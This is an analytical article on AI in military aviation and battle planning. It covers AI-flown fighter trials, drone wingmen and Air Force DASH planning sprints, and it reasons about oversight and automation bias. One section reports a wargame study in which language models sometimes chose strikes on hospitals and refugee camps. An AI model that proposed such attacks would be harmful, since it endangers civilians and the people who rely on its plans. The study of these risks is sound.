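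By the third flight, the agent, Centaur, was flying a Gripen E against a crewed Gripen D. It used data from the Gripen's own sensors, and both sides also received information from an airborne radar aircraft. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off the outside data to see whether the agent could cope without it. These variations made the trial a better test of decisions than one fixed set-up would have been. Centaur manoeuvred and "cued the pilot to fire" (Saab, 2025), but the missiles were simulated and the pilot could take back control at any time.

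Helsing says that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft on complex missions, but neither Helsing nor Saab has given a score for the fights. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab executive who flew with Centaur, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. His opinion is informed, but he also has a commercial interest.

Saab has since built its own AI agents and flown one in a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. RBC-Ukraine's *Saab протестувала власні ШІ-агенти в керуванні винищувачем Gripen E* dates the announcement to 3 November 2026. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects operational testing or use within months.

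Later X-62A tests used real sensors. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which an agent used an infrared sensor to track a live T-38 training jet and steered the X-62A into position behind or near it for an attack. The agent completed 27 intercepts, but the company doesn't say how many the agent attempted, so the success rate is unknown.

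The newest test aircraft in the United States are six ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, which the Air Force has modified under its VENOM programme. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* explains that the modifications let software work the throttle as well as the control surfaces. Engineers have run the software agents through simulated fights since 2024, first one against one, then two against two. The jets made their first check flights in June 2026, and an agent controlled one in flight in July, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*.

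So far, the agent's task has been to fly the aircraft. The Air Force has not announced a fight against a crewed jet or said exactly what information the agent received. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that on the July flight a pilot handled the take-off and stayed ready to take over. The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch, according to DARPA (2026), which calls this arrangement a human on the loop. The VENOM jets matter mostly for future tests, because six aircraft with standard F-16 systems allow tests with several jets at once, which a single experimental aircraft does not.

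### Why air combat suits machines

Developers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The agent starts by moving the controls more or less at random. Many times a second, it receives the positions and speeds of the aircraft and chooses its next control inputs. It gets a numerical reward for results such as reaching a firing position, and the training software adjusts the agent to make choices that led to higher rewards more likely. In self-play, which Helsing uses, the opponent is another copy of the agent, so it improves as the agent does.

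Training in simulation works well if a simulator can reproduce the task cheaply and if good and bad choices soon have different results. Close-range air combat meets both conditions, for much the same reasons that it lets pilots develop reliable intuition, but the machine gets far more practice. A Helsing executive estimated that Centaur had gained about 50 pilot-years of simulated experience in a few hours before the third flight. At 200 flying hours a year, that is 10,000 hours. Saab says its agents have trained for millions of hours.

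Machines have physical advantages as well. An agent doesn't black out under high g-forces, lose sight of the opponent while checking an instrument, or get tired. With a pilot aboard, though, it has to stay within the limits of the pilot's body.

The agent gained all that experience in a simulator. If the simulator slightly misrepresents how a missile behaves, more practice will make the agent better at exploiting the mistake. The differences from simulation that DARPA found in flight therefore matter, even though the team expected them. The reward also depends on human judgement, because designers decide beforehand how heavily to penalise a collision. If the penalty is small, the agent will take head-on shots, as happened in AlphaDogfight.

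### What the tests leave out

In all of these trials, the other aircraft was the agent's opponent. No airliners or friendly jets with broken transponders were present, so the agent never had to choose between shooting and going closer for a look, which is the part of the decision that the crew of USS Gettysburg got wrong.

Lockheed Martin tested identification separately in a trial called Project Overwatch. It flew an F-35 with an AI model that identified the sources of radio and radar signals and showed its answer on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled a new type of emitter, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. This could help a pilot a good deal, but the company gives no error rate. Knowing an aircraft's radar type also doesn't show what its crew intends. The two Iranian F-4s of 1988 were correctly identified, but the American captain still had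 to decide whether they were attacking.

A two-aircraft duel also leaves out surprise. Most of the victims in the combat records Watts reviewed did not notice the attack in time, and a trial that starts with both sides alert tests only the less common cases where the pilot does. The longer-range trials are closer to real combat because the agent has to manage what its sensors can detect.

Vulnerability to deception may be the hardest shortcoming to fix. An enemy who captures an agent's software, or fights it often enough, can search for situations it handles badly. Researchers did this in 2022 with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained another program to look for its weaknesses, and that program won most of its games against KataGo with a strategy that a good amateur can copy. KataGo had learned by playing copies of itself, which had never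 tried that strategy. A few flights against cooperative test pilots won't show whether an air-combat agent has a similar weakness.

The rules of engagement were also simpler than they would be in war. The agents kept to airspace boundaries and safe distances, which engineers can express as numbers. In war, a commander may also tell pilots to hold fire until the other side shows hostile intent, or to let an enemy escape across a border. The best move in a duel may then be illegal or politically disastrous. An agent could probably learn to obey such a rule in a simulator, but someone would first have to define "hostile intent" in terms it could apply.

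### Measuring whether pilots trust the agent

DARPA wanted agents to handle the dogfight so that the pilot could attend to the wider battle. That arrangement fails if the pilot keeps checking on the agent, so the agency tried to measure pilots' trust in flight. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted an L-29, a small two-seat training jet, with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical responses and head and eye movements. The pilot in the back seat had a battle-management task while the jet manoeuvred. The researchers inferred less trust when the pilot looked outside more often to see what the agent was doing and spent less time on the task.

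In the first flights, a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the agent commanded, so it seemed to the pilot in the back that the AI was flying. This let DARPA study pilots' reactions before it was safe to give the agent control. DARPA described the method in 2021 and said in 2023 that the Air Force's test pilot school was helping with the measurements. DARPA's announcements gave no figures for how much pilots trusted the agents.

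Where a pilot looks is better evidence of trust than a questionnaire, because people may say they trust a machine and still watch it anxiously. But gaze measures reliance, and more reliance is an improvement only if the agent performs well enough to justify it, since a pilot who never looks up from the task will miss the agent's mistakes. To test whether trust was well placed, the researchers would have to vary how good the agent was and see whether pilots checked the poor one more often. Pilots can also relax more easily with a safety pilot present than they could in combat.

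*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a flight in May 2024 in which Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force Secretary, rode in the X-62A while it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. Kendall said afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the AI with the decision to launch weapons. But he had seen it fly, and flying well is weak evidence that it would make good decisions about when to shoot. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's later air-combat programme, was more cautious, saying in 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform, and whether people could trust it, in the confusion of real war.

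### Who decides when the wingman has no pilot?

The US Air Force plans to send uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, into battle beside its fighters. It has chosen two types, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, and wants more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

The Fury fired its first missile, an AIM-120, over California's Mojave Desert on 15 July 2026. An Anduril executive said that the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the attack and the aircraft fired (45eNord.ca, *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120*, 2026). New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that the operator was on the ground and that the software also found the target, though the target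 existed only as data. The Vengeance fired the same type of missile at another digital target in November, this time from an internal weapons bay (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*, 2026).

Other countries have tested drones against harder targets. In late 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired an air-to-air missile, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a real target drone with an AIM-120, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force* (2026).

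DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the official US statement on the July shot, says that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. This is a principle of the programme, so the Air Force could relax it. US policy has no general ban on autonomous weapon release, although New Atlas presents the principle as one.

In an Air Force test in October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 directed one Fury drone in flight. The pilot gave it what Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, calls high-level directives, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside both types of drone during the summer without controlling them, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. Airforce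 Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres and tasks the October test included, so it is unclear how much the drone decided. An order to "go to that point and search", for example, would leave much less to the software than "protect me from the north".

As of early December 2026, the pilot or a ground operator chooses the task and orders each shot. The drone works out how to fly the task and carries out the steps of firing. The Air Force has tested these parts separately and has not announced a flight in which a fighter pilot ordered a drone to fire a real missile. Both types of drone were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December. Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* reported in late September that the service was still choosing a supplier for the software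 that will fly the missions. The division of work may change with that choice.

The official statement on the July shot leaves room for such a change. It says the drones can run the firing sequence by themselves "within pilot-defined parameters". Those parameters might be one identified aircraft and permission to fire in the next few seconds, which would keep the pilot in the loop. They might also be any aircraft of a certain type inside a certain area for the next ten minutes. In that case the pilot would still have given the order, but the drone would decide which aircraft fits it, and identification is the part of the decision that the AI pilots' trials left out.

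A narrow order keeps that judgement with the pilot but takes up the pilot's time. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to fly and fight as well as supervise. Saab expects an AI agent in the cockpit to free some of the pilot's attention, but a drone that asks permission to fire takes some of it up. With several drones, the requests could arrive together at the worst moment of a fight. The October flight, with one drone and simulated combat, was too small a test to show how many requests a pilot could judge properly.

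## Do battle managers plan better with AI?

Battle managers usually have more time than pilots, but they have more to coordinate. One strike may need different weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. The most direct public evidence on whether AI helps with this work comes from a series of US Air Force trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force held three in Las Vegas in 2025. Each time, software teams spent about two weeks building tools for one step of a battle manager's work, while battle managers tried the tools in a simulated war and told the developers what to change. The steps come from an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

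### April 2025: what can we do about this?

The first trial dealt with an early step, in which the battle manager works out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable when something appears on the battlefield. The action may be an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies. Four companies and a military coding team built tools for this step, and US and Canadian air battle managers used them.

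Henley (2025) describes the trial in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Battle managers first worked through a scenario with only their existing equipment, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new tools. Their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the battle managers had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

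The sevenfold gain in speed is the most useful figure in the series because it compares people working with and without the tools. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the run with the tools came second. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, but the Air Force could have ruled it out by having half the crews start with the tools. The figure also covers only speed. For errors, Henley compares the software's rate with the people's, but doesn't say how often people were wrong when they had the software's answers.

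### July 2025: many plans, some of them unworkable

The second trial was about choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team took part. Their tools ranked the weapons that could carry out each incoming task, often with reasons for the ranking. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that a task took about ten minutes without the tools and much less with them.

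In the trial, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with comparable accuracy, according to the U.S. Department of War. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Correcting a single algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

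Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the trials, was more reserved. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says that the software generated ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor on a day when clouds may block the sensor's view of the target. Claude thought two weeks was too short to build in the necessary checks. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

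Both accounts can be true, since many of the software's plans could have been unworkable even if the people's plans failed about as often. At the same error rate, software that generates more plans also produces more bad ones. If 30% of plans are bad, a crew that draws up three will have about one bad plan, while software that generates 300 will have about 90.

The speed claims need similar care. Breaking Defense divided the software's 1.25 plans a second by the crew's one plan every 5.3 minutes and got a 400-fold advantage. The software took eight seconds to produce a set of plans and the crew took 16 minutes, which is a 120-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. All three figures measure how quickly the software produced recommendations, and a battle manager still had to choose one.

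The tools suggested options that people would have missed. The simulation included weapons and sensors from other services, such as Navy destroyers, Army missile-defence batteries and satellites. One sergeant said that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without risking an aircraft. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. A battle manager without that training has much to gain from the software's suggestions, but is poorly placed to notice when one is wrong.

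### September 2025: 97% against 48%

In the third trial, the software had to build a whole course of action around a chosen weapon. It had to work out what else the attack needed (such as refuelling, jamming or reconnaissance), when each part should happen, and where everyone would end up afterwards. Seven teams again built the tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part.

The people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and the best tool scored 97%. These are the most impressive results of the series, and a gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss, although the two scores come from rather different tests.

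The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for the people as a group. Picking the best of several scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose seven equally good tools each have an 85% chance of getting any given plan right, and judges score 30 plans from each. The best of the seven will score about 93% on average, through luck alone. Luck of this kind can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, so outsiders can't tell whether 97% was typical or exceptional.

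The organisers also deliberately took the human planners outside their normal training, Ohlund says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Some problems were ordinary, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others involved a strange electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy ship adrift. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the group also included senior people. The 48% is therefore the score of a mixed group doing partly unfamiliar work. Experienced battle managers planning a routine airstrike would probably do better, since they could recognise the situation.

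The participants' own knowledge was also less useful than usual, because the organisers had replaced classified data with unclassified approximations so that companies could take part without months of security checks. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

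The company with the winning tool had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The software's time of under a minute excludes this work, which people did before timing began. In a war, stocks and positions change constantly, so someone would have to keep redoing the work or automate it.

Some of the 49-point gap may therefore come from help with memory and tidy data rather than better planning. The naval crews in the earlier experiment did better when an extra display kept track of the facts for them, although they still made every decision. The DASH organisers could have tested this by giving the battle managers the same well-prepared data in a searchable form, without generated plans. If their score had risen from 48% to 80%, for example, most of the gap could have been closed without software that plans.

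The organisers deliberately put the operators under time pressure. The stress lowered the human score but didn't affect the software. War would have the same effect, so this part of the software's advantage is real.

The simulation could not fully represent bad weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields and delays themselves, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. A plan that sent an infrared weapon into cloud might therefore have passed as valid. The organisers reported no hallucinations, meaning no invented or irrelevant outputs. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. She may have been using one of the weaker tools, or she may have meant that she would not choose every valid plan. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

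The share of valid plans is an indirect measure of decision quality, because a commander carries out only one plan. Suppose a crew draws up three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being valid. The chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%, so a crew that can recognise its best plan will carry out a valid one far more than 48% of the time. That advantage disappears if the crew makes the same mistake in all three plans.

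### People against software, or people with software?

The trials were supposed to be about human-machine teams, but most of the published figures compare people with software working alone.

| Trial | Published result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decision time cut to a seventh | People alone and people with the tools |
| April 2025 | Three times as many valid solutions; similar error rates | People alone and software |
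| July 2025 | 30 times more options; similar accuracy | People alone and software |
| September 2025 | 97% of plans valid against 48% | People alone and the best software |

In its tender for the July trial, published on the procurement website BidNet Direct, the Air Force planned to measure how quickly and accurately the human-machine team made decisions, how many opportunities to decide it missed, and how confident the operator was in the result. The Department of War says the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, and that Air Force researchers collected data on performance and workload. But the accuracy figure it gives is for the software. The results have come out through press releases and interviews, which don't give the number of participants or the scoring rules, and no technical report appears to be public.

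The trials show that software can produce plans much faster than people, and that in September the best tool's plans were also more often valid. They also give fairly good evidence that people decide faster with such tools. None of the published figures tests whether people with the software make better decisions than people alone, or than the software alone. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the trials, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently", and she may turn out to be right.

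A person can also make a good plan worse, so adding a battle manager doesn't necessarily improve on the software alone. Suppose that 97% of the software's plans are valid, and that a battle manager finds and repairs half of the bad ones. This adds 1.5 percentage points. If the battle manager also spoils 2% of the good plans, the team loses 1.9 points and does slightly worse than the software alone. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, the same rates of repair and error would add 15 points and take away 1.4. The people who tested the weaker tools in July may have added a good deal, but those using the best tool in September had very little room to improve on it.

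In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Mullins and Fiore had 28 military personnel complete ten missions in a simulated combat environment, alternating between missions with and without a decision-support system. Alternating reduces the advantage that practice gives the assisted missions when they all come last. The participants performed better relative to their workload when they had the system. But the system prompted them to switch between tasks and helped them divide the work, so we can learn little from the result about software that writes plans. The ratio of performance to workload could also have improved mainly because the work felt easier.

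### Three hundred plans for each problem

In the July trial, the software took an hour to produce 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds reading each one would need 50 minutes for a single problem, about three times as long as the operators in Claude's account needed to write three plans by hand. Reading all 6,000 would take nearly 17 hours.

Ten seconds is also optimistic, because to notice that an infrared weapon won't work in cloud, the reader has to know how the weapon finds its target and check the weather over the target at the time of the attack.

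Nobody would read all 300 plans. If 20 problems arrive in an hour, a battle manager has three minutes for each. That is enough to read 18 plans at ten seconds each, with no time left to think about them. The tools ranked their recommendations by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the situation, so a hurried person would read the first few and pick one. The ranking then matters much more than the number of plans. A tool that put three good plans at the top of a list of ten would be more useful than one that put them far down a list of 300.

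Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the computer would eventually make and prioritize all the recommendations, leaving the person to "just make some final decisions". He calls this a human on the loop, but as the terms are usually used, the person would still be in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval. However, they would see only the few plans the software had selected.

Reading several plans from the top of the list is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because their errors may have a common cause. If correcting one algorithm would have raised a tool's validity from 70% to more than 90%, that algorithm caused about two-thirds of the tool's errors. If errors were independent at 70% validity, the chance that the first five plans were all bad would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. But if the software doesn't account for cloud, all five may call for infrared weapons on a cloudy day.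 Engineers can, however, remove a shared error from every future plan with one correction, which is much quicker than retraining hundreds of battle managers.

In its tender for the September trial, also on BidNet Direct, the Air Force expected the software to generate more courses of action than people could make sense of by hand. It suggested displaying them as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join many items. Such a diagram might show at a glance that 200 of the 300 plans depend on the same tanker, so the battle manager could check the tanker once instead of reading 200 plans.

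Major General Luke Cropsey was in charge of buying the Air Force's battle-management systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues for limiting the software to uses narrow enough that people have a good sense of what the answer should look like and can check it. Choosing a weapon for one target fits that description when the battle manager knows the weapons. The September problems fit it badly because operators were least able to check the software's work on them, although that was also where it helped most.

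### The 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three steps in a larger trial. Tools from different companies worked out the possible actions, matched weapons to them and built the plans, while software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data from one tool to the next. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but could finish five or six in that time with the tools (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

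This is one officer's estimate, and some of the gain may have come from his team's week of practice. But the estimate appears to cover the whole task, including the time people took, which the 400-fold figure leaves out. A five- or sixfold gain means each task took about ten minutes. If the software needed less than a minute of that, people spent most of the rest reading, discussing and deciding, and faster software would save them little time.

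Errors also build up when steps are joined. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right 73% of the time. Ohlund had told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in developing a plan that a force can carry out. If each of the 13 steps were right 97% of the time, the whole chain would be free of errors only about 67% of the time, unless a later step or a person caught some of them. The Air Force has not said how many of the plans in the May trial were valid. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Ohlund said afterwards that the analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled those of the previous trials.

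Another DASH trial followed in July 2026, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, which worked both with and without the companies' tools, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Software measured each run as it happened, so the Air Force should have the data to compare teams properly. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools speeded up the work, but gives no accuracy figures. In the same article, Ohlund says the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems are closer to those of war, but they will make a percentage of "valid" plans harder to interpret, because experienced judges may disagree about which plans are valid.

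### A workable plan can still be unlawful

A plan to bomb a missile launcher beside an apartment block may have the right weapon, enough fuel and good timing, and still be unlawful because too many people are at home. The tools in the first DASH trial had to respect limits such as rules of engagement. For the third trial, Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route among the factors the software considered. The Air Force has not said whether the judges who scored plans as "viable and tactically valid" also checked that they were lawful.

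*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets. Each simulation was an air conflict among six unnamed nations, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, a nation could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to airstrikes. Five of the actions were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Three models played 30 simulations each.

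All three models sometimes chose civilian targets, doing so at least once in about two-thirds of the simulations with Meta's Llama 3.1, a third with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a sixth with Google's Gemini 2.5. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate how many civilians each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, would kill. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a model that seems restrained at the start of a crisis may become less so later.

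Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' choices. Six nations choosing three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes, about 1.4% of that maximum. If planning software made the same error in 1.4% of its plans, about four in every 300 plans would include a strike on a civilian target.

The true rate for military software could be much lower or higher. Half of the actions on Drinkall's list were strikes, which may have nudged the models towards violence, and no people played the same game for comparison. The models were also early by late-2026 standards, and the companies had not adapted them for military use. The experiment is better evidence that models differ than that any particular model is dangerous. Two tools could score the same for workable plans but differ widely in how much civilian harm they propose,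 and a buyer who measured only workability would miss that difference.

Hospitals and refugee camps are easy to protect when their locations are known, because developers can remove them from the target list. A launcher beside an apartment block is harder, because it is a lawful target and the decision to attack depends on how many people are nearby and how much the attack would achieve. Software that generates many options could help by proposing a smaller bomb or an attack later at night. But someone has to compare those options for civilian harm as well as fuel and timing, and ten seconds per plan is too little time to do so.

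## Does a human check catch the machine's errors when time is short?

A battle manager checking the best planning tool in the September trial could have made the overall results worse by spoiling a few good plans while repairing the bad ones. The same trade-off applies whenever a person checks a machine, and it is easiest to calculate when a decision has two possible answers, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile.

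Suppose the machine is right with probability p. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and overturns a share a of the right ones. Final accuracy is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)c, where the first term is the right answers the person leaves alone and the second is the wrong answers they correct. The check improves accuracy only if the person removes more errors than they add, which requires (1 − p)c to be greater than pa.

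Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a person overturns 5% of its right answers. If the person catches half of its errors, final accuracy is 85.5% + 5%, or 90.5%, slightly better than the machine alone. If the person catches only a fifth of them, final accuracy is 87.5%, worse than the machine alone.

A more accurate machine is harder to improve on. A human check raises accuracy only if the share of the machine's errors that the person catches (c) is more than p ÷ (1 − p) times the share of its right answers that they overturn (a), where p is the machine's accuracy. That ratio is 2.3 for a machine that is right 70% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Someone who catches every error of the 99% machine will still lower its accuracy if they overturn more than about 1% of its right answers.

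The formula assumes that the person finishes each check in time. Suppose the person who catches half the errors finishes only 80% of the checks before the deadline. With a human on the loop, the machine's answer stands in the other 20%, and accuracy stays at about 90%. With a human in the loop, an unfinished check means holding fire. If half the contacts are hostile, holding fire is wrong half the time, and accuracy drops to about 82%.

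Accuracy also treats all errors equally. If a mistaken shot does nine times as much harm as holding fire against an attacker, preventing one such shot is worth letting up to eight attackers through. A check can therefore lower accuracy and still be worthwhile if the person mostly catches the more harmful kind of error.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as treating an airliner as hostile because the software labelled it hostile. An officer makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as missing an approaching missile that the software did not flag. Both errors lower *c*. Algorithm aversion, which is rejecting correct advice, raises *a*.

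The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s. Research on it began with pilots on simulated flights, where the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or reported one that didn't exist. Some pilots missed the unreported problems and acted on the false reports. Mosier and Skitka attributed these errors to people relying on the machine's output instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves.

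A moderate level of distrust, between bias and aversion, helps only if the person distrusts the machine more when it is wrong. To judge when that is, they usually need some evidence of their own. Someone who instead overturns a fifth of the machine's answers at random has a and c both equal to 0.2, which lowers the accuracy of a machine that is right 90% of the time to 74%.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

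Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden.

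After their first answer, participants usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much and that those who know more recognise its limits.

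The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because changing an answer to follow the advice is correct when the advice is right. Most participants were also poor at the task, with an average of 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

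The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the study's statistical model estimated 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

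Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. The model adjusts for practice scores and still finds a gap, but five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have missed much of the effect of skill. The public had also taken part three years before the cadets, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

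The cadets took account of what they were told about the adviser's reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The matched public sample made almost no distinction between the two. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right in this experiment, but a crew that took such information seriously would have an advantage with a real system.

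### Aversion or agreement?

Measured algorithm aversion was almost the same for the cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. They point out that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI. A larger problem is that the count apparently includes people who had given the right answer before the AI did, and so had no reason to switch.

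The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and on average four-ninths of those came with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials. The published total of 516 is close to that, so it must include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If half of the 516 trials had correct advice, the 229 cases of "aversion" make up 89% of that half. That share is surely too high for all of them to be rejections of correct advice, because the cadets could identify most of the aircraft unaided.

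We can roughly correct for this by assuming that people did as well in these rounds as in practice. With 77% of their first answers right, the cadets would already have agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 trials where it was correct. In the other 59, they needed its help and rejected it 30 times, or about half the time. The same calculation for the public gives 304 rejections in 382 trials, or about four-fifths. The true figures may be rather different, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Still, two groups with the same measured aversion could have differed a great deal in how often they turned down help they needed.

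On the same assumptions, the cadets overturned about 12% of the AI's right answers and reached the right answer in about 69% of the trials where it was wrong. With these values of a and c in the formula, their check would improve on the accuracy of any machine that was right less than about 86% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right only half the time, so the check was well worth having. If the machine were right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would lower accuracy to 87%, although cadets who knew how good the machine was would presumably overrule it less often.

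Neither experiment isolates the effect of the time limit, because the only untimed rounds were practice rounds without advice. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both picture difficulty and time allowed. They also always came second, when participants may have been tired or more used to taking advice. Horowitz and Kahn don't say whether the clock was still running when people gave their final answer.

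### What changes when the clock is running

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied the time pressure directly. Their participants, recruited online, played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored one point, and a workable but inferior one half a point. By this measure, the AI adviser was 70% accurate.

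In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a 60-second countdown for each alien. The countdown turned red at zero but did not force them to answer. One group had no aid, a second saw the AI's advice with the question, a third saw it only after giving their own answer, and a fourth had a mixture of the three.

| Aid | Score without timer | Score with timer | Bad advice followed without timer | Bad advice followed with timer |
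|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

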